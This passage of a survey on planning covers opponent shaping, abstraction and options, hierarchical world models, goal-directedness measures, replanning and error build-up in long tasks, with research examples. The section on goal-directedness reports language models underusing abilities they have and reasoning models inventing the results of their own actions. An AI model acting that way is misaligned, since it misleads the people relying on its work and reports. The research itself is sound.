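*Outlearning extortioners* later argued that "unbending" strategies can resist an extortioner and lead it to play more fairly. But extortion can withstand this pressure when players get an extra reward for doing better than their opponent, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

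Extortion is also a poor strategy for a whole population. If two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's gain, which is possible only if neither gains anything. Both then get 1, while two cooperators get 3 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) showed that extortion does not last in evolving populations. Extortioners could avoid harming each other by recognising their own kind, but other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. More generous strategies from the same family do better in such populations.

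In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found that none performed well in every setting.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

An extortioner keeps its own strategy fixed and relies on the opponent learning to cooperate. In *opponent shaping*, the player is also learning, and it takes into account how its choices affect what the opponent learns.

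The first well-known method was LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, such as the weights of their networks, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent would stay the same. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

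V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, η is the size of that step, and ∇₂ means the direction in θ₂ that increases a quantity fastest. The important point is that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, so the first player can influence it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives the resulting update, with δ as the player's own step size:

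θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies the effect of a change in the opponent's policy on the player's reward by the effect of the player's policy on the direction in which the opponent learns.

A small example shows what the extra term does. Player 1 offers a reward x, and player 2 gives an amount of help y. Their payoffs are

V₁ = y − x²/2 and V₂ = xy − y²/2

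Player 2 learns to give help y equal to the reward x. An ordinary learner in player 1's place accounts only for how the reward lowers its own payoff, so it reduces x to 0. Player 2 then stops helping, and both get nothing. A LOLA learner also accounts for the effect of x on player 2's learning. Each unit of help is worth 1 to player 1, and raising x by 1 raises player 2's gradient by 1, so the extra term in player 1's update is η × 1 × 1. With η = 0.5, x settles at 0.5, giving player 1 a payoff of 0.375 and player 2 a payoff of 0.125. With η = 1, player 1 offers the same reward it would choose if it could commit to one in advance.

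In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners tend to defect. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA learners with simple policies usually learn tit for tat and cooperate. Neither is rewarded for being fair. Each learns to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection because this teaches the other to cooperate.

LOLA, however, requires the opponent's policy and learning rule, or estimates of them, and looks only one learning step ahead. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, and it tries to make the two players' assumptions consistent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that LOLA can push players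 away from an equilibrium they have already reached. In the example above, leaving the equilibrium at x = 0 benefits both players, but in other games both may keep pushing for more, each expecting the other to yield, and both do worse. The paper restores a term that LOLA dropped and limits the shaping when it would make learning unstable.

Another approach, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), learns from experience how opponents respond over many learning steps. It treats the opponent's learning as a longer game, so it does not need a formula for how the opponent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this approach to language models.

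A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, also works with more than two players. It relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is for a player than that player's usual behaviour. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula that replaces player i's ordinary advantage Aᵢ at time t:

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σ(j ≠ i) [Σ(k < t) γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t)

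The inner sum measures how well things have gone for player i so far, with recent events counting more because γ is less than 1. The formula favours actions that also benefit the other players if things have gone well, and actions that harm them if things have gone badly. The strength of this effect depends on β. The result resembles tit for tat, but it applies to games with many possible actions and no obvious "cooperate" move.

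Shaping has no effect on an opponent that has stopped learning, such as Pluribus. If player 2 in the reward example had fixed its help at zero, a LOLA learner that still expected it to learn would keep offering 0.5, losing 0.125 a round and getting nothing in return.

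## Abstraction: planning in larger steps

Forcing moves make a long plan easier by limiting the opponent's replies. *Abstraction* drops detail so that a player can plan in fewer, larger steps. For example, Dreamer 4's route to a diamond took more than 20,000 actions, but a person could describe it in a few steps.

### What subgoals save

If a player in a maze has four choices at every step, there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible plans of 24 steps. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need nearly nine years to check them all.

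Now suppose the player knows four subgoals six steps apart, and the last is the goal itself. These subgoals reduce the work by replacing one 24-step search with four six-step searches. Each search has 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, so all four have 4 × 4⁶ = 16,384, which the same computer could check in a sixtieth of a second.

The saving depends on four assumptions:

- The player already knows the subgoals and their order.
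- Each subgoal is within six steps of the one before.
- A route through the subgoals is good enough, even if the best route misses them.
- The way the player reaches one subgoal does not spoil the next.

The player can do without the first assumption and still not need much computation. If each of the first three subgoals has ten possible places, the player has to search from the start and from 30 other places. That makes 31 × 4,096 = 126,976 sequences, which is still very few.

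The last assumption causes more trouble. In a well-known example, block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to put A on B and B on C, and the planner treats these as two separate subgoals.

The planner has to undo whichever subgoal it achieves first before it can achieve the other. If it starts by putting A on B, it must first move C to the table, and it then has to take A off B again before it can move B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, it can do that at once, but A is now at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take B off C to reach it.

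The correct plan has only three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. It starts on one subgoal, switches to the other, and then returns to the first. This problem is called the *Sussman anomaly*, after Gerald Sussman, whose planning program encountered it in the early 1970s.

A planner can avoid the problem here by adding "C on the table" as a subgoal and building from the bottom up, as the rules for spelling FRUITCAKE do. But some problems have no convenient order. For example, someone who has solved one face of a Rubik's Cube has to disturb it, at least for a while, to solve the rest.

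### Options: abstraction over time

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed a general way to plan with larger steps, which they called *options*. An option has three parts, as *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

- an initiation condition, which determines where the option may start;
- a policy, which chooses the individual actions while the option runs;
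- a termination condition, which determines when it ends.

"Leave the room" could be an option. It can start anywhere in the room, its policy moves the player towards the door, and it ends in the corridor. If someone puts a chair in the way, the policy can steer the player around it without a new plan. A player with options can therefore plan which option to use and let a reactive policy carry it out.

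To plan with an option o from state s, a player needs to predict the reward it will collect on the way and where it will end up. Let γ be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and let k be the number of steps the option takes. Then

R(s, o) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)rₖ

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ(k) γ^k × the probability that o ends in s′ after k steps

V(s) = max(o) [R(s, o) + Σ(s′) P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

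Suppose γ is 0.9, the corridor is worth 10, and there are no rewards on the way. If leaving the room takes three steps half the time and five steps otherwise, P is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.66, and the option is worth 6.6. The planner never has to simulate the individual steps. An ordinary action is an option that ends after one step, so the planner can use the same formula to compare it with one that takes many steps.

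More options do not always help, because each one adds a branch to the search. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) describe two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. The direct path to the hallway crosses an area where each step carries a penalty of 1, so the best route goes around it.

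One option for reaching the hallway took the shortest path, through the penalties, while another took rewards into account and went around them. Planning with the reward-aware option was much faster than planning with only single actions. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than with only single actions, probably because the best plan rarely used that option but the planner still had to consider it everywhere.

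*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng et al., 2025) lets MuZero learn options from its own play. For each state, an extra part of the network predicts the longest sequence of actions, up to a limit, that the player is more likely than not to follow. If each of the next four actions has a probability of 0.8, the first three together have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.51 and all four have 0.41, so the option contains the first three. Each state has at most one option, which adds at most one branch to the search there. The world model then predicts the result of the whole sequence in one step.

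In a simple maze, four options replaced 30 single moves. On 26 Atari games, where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the average rose from 923% without options to 1,054% with options of up to three actions. With options of up to six actions, the search looked an average of 24.9 steps ahead instead of 14.5, but the score was slightly lower, at 1,026%. In *Bank Heist*, longer options made play worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the world model had to learn the effects of too many different sequences. About three-quarters of the options repeated a single action, such as walking straight ahead. Because each option is a fixed sequence, it can't respond to a surprise halfway through, as the options of 1999 could.

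### Abstraction over states

A planner can also save work by treating different positions as the same. The tic-tac-toe planner did this when it counted all the empty corners as one choice and all the edges as another.

Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared rules for merging positions in 2006. Three of the possible rules, from strict to loose, are:

- **Same consequences.** Each action brings the same reward in both positions and leads, with the same probabilities, to positions that the planner also treats as the same. Symmetrical tic-tac-toe boards meet this condition once the planner matches up their squares.
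- **Same action values.** Each action is worth the same in both positions, assuming the best play afterwards, even if it leads to different places.
- **Same best action.** The player should do the same thing in both positions, though the results may differ.

The third rule is enough for a reactive player, which only needs to know what to do, but not for a planner. Suppose O can move to either of two positions, and O's best next move in both is the centre. That move wins in one position but only draws in the other. A planner that has merged the two positions can't tell which to aim for, so it may choose the one that only draws.

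The second rule avoids this mistake but depends on the goal. If three in a row now loses, two positions whose actions had equal values may no longer match. Mirror-image boards still match, because the new goal applies equally to both. MuZero's hidden states are closer to the second kind of abstraction, so it has difficulty with a new goal.

### How people simplify a game

In a 1973 study of abstraction in chess, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a position to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. With randomly placed pieces, the master's advantage disappeared.

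The players put pieces down in bursts separated by pauses, and the pieces in a burst were often connected, for instance because one defended another. Chase and Simon concluded that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. The experiment had only three players, and later studies with many more found that masters do have a small advantage on random boards. It also doesn't show that masters plan in chunks, because it tested only memory.

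Mark Ho and colleagues tested planning more directly in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). Participants moved through mazes on a screen, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers' theory was that people plan on a simplified map that leaves some obstacles out, and that they choose the map with the highest

value = success of the resulting plan in the real maze − cost of keeping the obstacles in mind

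A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible maps, each including a different subset of the obstacles. Suppose the player wants to minimize the number of steps plus the number of obstacles remembered. The player should then include a wall if forgetting it would lead to a five-step detour, and leave it out if no sensible route goes near it.

People were more aware of the obstacles that they should keep according to the theory, including some that were far from their route but mattered when choosing it. But the theory doesn't explain how people find a good map, and comparing all 128 maps would take more work than planning with the full maze.

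In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what people do before they have any experience of a game. They created 121 games in which players place pieces in rows on a grid, varying the board, the number of moves per turn and the winning condition. More than 1,000 people took part in their experiments.

The model represents a beginner who looks only one move ahead. It scores each move by how much the move helps the player make a line and how much it blocks the opponent, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. It estimates whether a game is fair by simulating about six complete games played this way.

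In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated how likely each side was to win. The model accounted for 81% of the variation between games in their average answers. This is about as much as any model could, because half the participants' answers accounted for 82% of the variation in the other half's. A model that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%, and random play for 47%.

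Another 302 people played 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe against each other, once each. The one-move model explained their moves best in 37 of the 41 games. Deeper models did about as well late in the game, when there were fewer moves to consider. People who practise a game also learn to search deeper.

These beginners seem to have relied on the general idea that building lines is progress, instead of searching deeply. That idea is also an abstraction, and it can fail. The model fitted people's play less well in games where completing a line loses. All the games resembled ones the participants probably knew, so the results may not apply to a completely unfamiliar game.

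### Built by hand or learned

Engineers can give a machine its abstractions. Many robots plan with hand-written steps such as "pick up" and "put down", then work out the arm movements for each step. People can inspect these steps, and the robot can combine them in a new order without practice. But the plan can include only steps and objects that someone has put into the model.

*SLAP* (2025) shows this weakness and a partial remedy. In one test, the planner's model was missing the top block of a stack. With the ordinary planner, the robot tried to grasp the second block, hit the top one, and succeeded 2% of the time. With learned shortcuts, including a "slap" that moves several objects at once, it succeeded 78% of the time.

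Another approach is to learn the subgoals. Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a manager that chooses a hidden state of a learned world model as a goal and a worker that tries to reach it. A manager like this can choose a state that the worker can't reach, or that could never occur. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls such a subgoal "a model-induced fiction".

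*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that uses two learned world models, one slow and one fast, and needs neither rewards nor a worker trained for a particular task. The slow model predicts the effect of a *macro-action*, a short code for a whole stretch of movement. The planner searches for macro-actions that lead towards a goal given as a picture, and takes the first state the slow model predicts as its subgoal. It then uses the fast model to find individual actions that reach the subgoal, carries out some of them, and plans again.

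The researchers compared it with planners that used only the fast model.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot moves a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot moves a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot opens or closes a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulated block pushing, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Longest routes in unfamiliar simulated mazes | 44% | 83% |

A one-level planner fails to move the cup because it tries to make the scene look more like the goal straight away. To pick up the cup, the arm must first move away from where it should finish, and the subgoals make this detour worthwhile. The slow model is also more accurate over longer times. To predict two seconds ahead, it makes one prediction, while the fast model makes up to 16, each based on the last, so the fast model's errors build up.

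Adding a second level does not always improve a planner. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added subgoals to an existing planner, LeWorldModel, without retraining it, and performance on long tasks did not improve. The planner could often reach ideal subgoals that the researchers supplied, but those the new level generated were less reliable and came at the wrong times. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) tries to keep generated subgoals realistic by restricting the search to a limited range of possibilities, but its method takes longer to choose an action than a reactive policy does.

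### A separate description for each timescale

In the two-level planner, both models describe the world the same way. Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 that each level should have its own description, with less detail at higher levels. He argued that a system can't predict every detail of the distant future and doesn't need to, so it should learn what to leave out.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, built a version of this design in *H-JEPA* (2026). Each level turns its input into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one and the action. Each higher level takes its input from the level below and predicts twice as far ahead per step. A level could make prediction easy by turning every situation into the same list, so training includes a penalty that prevents this.

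The planner starts at the top. With E as the top level's description and F as its predictions, it looks for the large actions a₁ … aₙ that minimise

‖F(a₁ … aₙ) − E(goal)‖²

The first state on this path becomes the subgoal for the level below, which does the same in smaller steps. The bottom level chooses the actual movements.

In a test of the design, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. The higher levels kept information about the robot's position but not its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. The robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three, and 63% with four. Three levels that shared one description did about half as well as three that each had their own.

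Dropping the legs helps because the goal depends only on location. At the bottom level, almost everywhere in the maze looks equally far from the goal, whereas at higher levels the distance shrinks steadily along the corridors. To see how much this better measure of distance contributes, Zhang and colleagues used it with ordinary one-level planning. With the measure from the two-level system, the success rate was 31%, close to the full planner's 39%. With the measure from the three-level system, it was at most 22%, so most of that system's success depended on using subgoals as well.

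The higher levels dropped detail only in environments where some things changed at least about twice as fast as others. In two tasks that involved moving objects, they dropped little. With videos of real robots in many different rooms, the system kept detail about the room, which is easy to predict, and lost detail about the robot. The researchers fixed this by also training it to work out which action had taken place between two states. They then compared its plans with the movements of human operators, but did not run the plans on a robot.

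In another maze, the higher levels gradually lost information about a dot that moved independently and sometimes jumped at random. This helped because the dot didn't affect the task. But the training includes no reward, so the system might also lose information about an equally unpredictable opponent, even though the detail that is hardest to predict may decide who wins a competitive game.

### Abstractions made during play

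Sutton wants agents to keep creating abstractions throughout their lives. The world is too complex for designers to anticipate what an agent will need, Sutton argued in a lecture that The Tech (2026) reported. Sutton's proposal is the OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". MIT CSAIL lists its five steps:

1. Create a new feature, meaning something the agent can recognise about its situation.
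2. Set a subproblem of achieving that feature.
3. Learn to solve the subproblem, which produces an option.
4. Learn a model of what the option does.
5. Plan with the model.

In the two-room example, the feature would be standing in the hallway, and the option would be a way to get there that avoids the penalties. The agent could then build new features from what it has learned and repeat the steps, so its abstractions could keep growing. All parts of the system would learn continually, with no separate training phase.

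OaK is still mainly a research plan. According to galtay's summary of a 2025 talk, Sutton said that some parts appeared to be done, others were waiting for better continual learning, and another had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on learning from experience.

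The two-room experiment supports one part of the proposal, that subproblems should take the original rewards into account. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) comes closer to implementing the whole cycle. Its agent learns options together with a model of their effects, and it creates a new subgoal when none of its existing options for a goal works well enough after training.

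### Abstractions inside sequence models and in language

A machine may also pick up abstractions by learning to predict what others do. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. The networks learned to predict each agent's next action and observation without being given the agents' goals. A linear probe could still decode the current subgoal from a network's internal activity.

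The researchers then used these subgoals to control the network. For each subgoal, they learned a matrix U and changed the activity of a middle layer from e to e + Ue, which made the network pursue that subgoal over many steps. By switching between matrices, they got the network to complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in its training.

Next, they trained a second network to find the subgoals without labels. At each step it keeps a code z for the current subgoal and may replace it with a new candidate z̃:

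zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The old subgoal continues when β is near 0, and a new one begins when β is near 1. The network learned to switch almost exactly when the recorded agents changed subgoals. In effect, it had discovered options, with the grid of numbers supplying the policy and β determining when each option ends.

This made a large difference on new tasks that gave a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The original network, which chose one action at a time, succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely for reinforcement learning to improve it. Learning to choose whole subgoals led to a high success rate, while every other method the group tried was still failing after a million attempts. Training both networks together from the start also failed, because the second network then usually switched only once, at the beginning.

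The experiment is the strongest evidence here that predicting single actions can produce useful larger steps. But Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks from subgoals, so the recordings already contained that structure. They also warn that the advantage may not carry over to larger models and less controlled tasks.

Human language offers a more direct source, because it already has words for many useful steps, such as "open the door" or "find a key". In the comparison from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the robot policy π0.5-DROID, which takes its instructions in words, moved the cup in 68% of attempts and the box in 36%. The two-level planner moved them in 70% and 60% of attempts, with far less training data. The π0.5-DROID result shows that words can give a robot a goal, but not that the robot divides the goal into verbal subgoals.

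Language models can write such subgoals themselves. In *HiPER* (2026), a model writes a subgoal and keeps it for several turns while choosing individual actions, deciding at each turn whether to replace it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) gives a language model skills written as code and examines how much they help compared with single actions. Some language-model agents also write a symbolic model of a game while playing it.

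A written subgoal saves work only if the agent keeps it for several actions, because an agent that writes a new one every turn is still planning one step at a time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses agents whose subgoals are unstable. An agent should keep a subgoal for as many actions as it normally requires, and change it only when it is complete or no longer makes sense.

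## Setting a goal and holding to it

An agent has to keep a goal or subgoal long enough to reach it, but it may have to change its actions along the way. If someone moves the target, or a button that used to open a door now locks it, an agent pursuing a goal should do something different. Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it changes in the right way as the goal changes, or as the effects of the agent's actions change.

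### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left the other 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. An experimenter can change how slippery the ice is or how often the cheese is on each side, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see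 what it then chooses.

| Mouse ends up on the side it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

To pass, a mouse must respond both when the cheese moves and when the ice starts reversing most of its moves. Always going right works as well as possible under the original conditions but fails when the cheese moves. A mouse that always aims for the side with more cheese copes with that change, but it fails when the ice changes because it should then aim away from the cheese.

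The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter alters the ice for a single trial without warning, even a perfectly goal-directed mouse will choose wrongly.

Passing the test shows that a system has a goal, but not that it plans. A mouse could learn by trial and error which way to aim without predicting where it will slide.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict what it will do. MEG compares two predictions of a player's actions, one assuming that the player is pursuing a certain goal and one assuming that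 it acts at random.

Real players make mistakes, so the first prediction has to allow for them. For a single decision, it gives each action a the probability

π(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ(b) exp(β U(b))

where U(a) is how well the action serves the goal on average, and the sum covers all available actions b. The number β sets how reliably the player picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always chooses the best action. The observer uses the β that predicts the player best. With n available actions, the score is then

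MEG = average of [log π(a) − log(1/n)]

over the actions the player actually takes. If the player makes several decisions, the observer adds up their scores.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving its score a minus sign if the two cases need to be distinguished.

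The score depends on which results the observer measures. A tic-tac-toe player that follows a fixed rule is perfectly goal-directed towards making exactly the moves it makes, but the observer learns nothing from this. Easier goals also give lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world with a cliff, the best possible player scored lower, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that a player was aiming for it.

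### The thermostat objection

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The goal of keeping the room at 20°C predicts nearly everything it does, so it should score close to the maximum on MEG. Yet it has no world model and follows one simple rule.

One reply is to accept that a thermostat has a goal, in Dennett's limited sense that the goal helps to predict what the thermostat does. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as evidence of goal-directedness. One on-off decision can provide only a little evidence, but it adds up over many decisions, so a thermostat that runs all winter could still reach a high total.

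A thermostat on its own fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it doesn't adapt when its switch has a different effect. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning it on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

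The same reasoning applies to a trained neural network. Its weights no longer change, so it generally cannot adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining it in the new environment would produce a different policy. Similarly, the complete table of tic-tac-toe moves can't adapt to new rules, but the program that filled it in can.

A drawback of this reply is that it also excludes a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search, even though assuming that the network is trying to win still helps predict its next move. MEG measures how useful it is, in familiar conditions, to describe a system by its goal, while the causal test determines whether the system would still pursue that goal if its usual actions stopped working.

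### Plans, feedback and replanning

Even with a clear goal, a player has to decide how closely to follow its plan. It could carry out a fixed plan without looking at the results. It could use feedback, as a thermostat does, and choose each action by a simple rule from what it observes now. Or it could use *receding-horizon control*, in which it plans several steps ahead, takes only the first step, observes the result and plans again. With a horizon of H steps, it looks for the actions that maximise

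r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + V(s_H)

where r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards and V(s_H) is the estimated value of the state at the end of the plan. The horizon "recedes" because it moves one step further away each time the player takes a step. A chess engine works in this way when it searches, makes one move, waits for the reply and searches again.

Suppose a player in a corridor has one exit gate six squares to the west and another six squares to the east. It has ten moves to get out, and it sets off west. After two moves, the west gate closes. A player with a fixed plan walks into the closed gate, while one that replans turns around and reaches the east gate, eight squares away, on its last move. The feedback rule "go to the nearest open gate" works as well as replanning here.

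Suppose a clock shows from the start that the west gate will close after four moves. The feedback rule doesn't use the clock. If it happens to send the player west, the gate closes when the player is ten squares from the other exit with six moves left. A player that looks ahead predicts this and goes east immediately.

Replanning can also go wrong. Suppose both gates stay open, but a guard is wandering around, and the player expects a three-move delay on whichever route the guard is closer to. The player takes one step west, and the guard drifts west too. The west route now appears to take 5 + 3 = 8 moves and the east route 7, so the player turns back. By the time the player reaches the middle, the guard has drifted east, so the player turns west again. If this continues, the player is still in the middle after ten moves. Every turn was correct according to the latest estimate, but the player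 would have got out in nine moves by walking steadily in either direction, even with the delay.

One remedy for this dithering is to change plans only when the new plan is better by a clear margin, such as three moves. The player then no longer turns back when the guard moves, because doing so would save only one move. The player still turns back when a gate closes, because the old plan has become impossible.

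Frequent replanning can help a good deal. *PilotRL* (2025) tested a small language model on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. The success rate fell by 14.96% when the agent replanned every five steps instead of every step. The agent took 24.5 steps on average when it replanned every five steps, 18.2 when it replanned every two, and fewer still when it replanned at every step. However, the researchers had trained the model to update its plan at every step, which may have put the other settings at a disadvantage.

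### How errors build up

A player may choose the right plan and still make a mistake while carrying it out. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting t steps right is pᵗ. At 99% reliability per step, its chance of getting all of 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn the formula around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

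H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that one error ruins the task. If a player that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand causes lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Whether it can repair a mistake depends on the game. In a maze, a player can walk back from a wrong turn, but in Sokoban it can't pull a box out of a corner.

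The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

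Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. With an error-free record, large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

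Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have benefited from reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of likely text, or from not seeing their earlier reasoning. Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, while the large models that answered directly could add no more than six.

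Adding numbers is much simpler than playing a game, and the experiment tested models from 2025. But it shows that a failure late in a long task does not prove that a model planned badly.

### Not trying hard enough

A model can also fall short because it doesn't use abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measure goal-directedness as

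GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. A weak player can therefore score 1 if it does its best. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm, it scores 2/3.

To estimate R*, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful player would measure each block several times and average the results. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block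 more than once, but it measured each only once and built a poor arrangement.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and did particularly well at carrying out a plan when the researchers changed some of the models' actions at random and interrupted them with extracts from Wikipedia. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was its only task, but it did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

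These scores may have causes other than low effort. A model may have learned in training to keep its work short, in which case it is balancing two goals. It may also be unable to combine skills it can use separately. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions.

### Long games and long tasks

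Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, a 1990s role-playing game that takes many hours and has a clear end. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built the *harness*, the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run. In the second run, which used an unchanged harness, the model finished the game in 406.5 hours, about half the time of the first. The model could make mistakes over such a long run and still finish because a player who loses a battle in Pokémon can heal and try again.

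A player can finish a game without taking a direct route to the goal. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) measured how many frames of game time models took to reach the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Compared with the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0× |
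| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8× |

The researchers also let agents edit a complete list of actions and replay it, usually 200 times. On one level, they gave every agent a successful but slow run of 9,498 frames to improve, and none made it more than 12% faster. When the agents had to find their own route, five of the six finished about four to five times as fast as they had when starting from the slow run. These agents had kept refining a poor plan when they could have made a much better one, which is the opposite problem to dithering.

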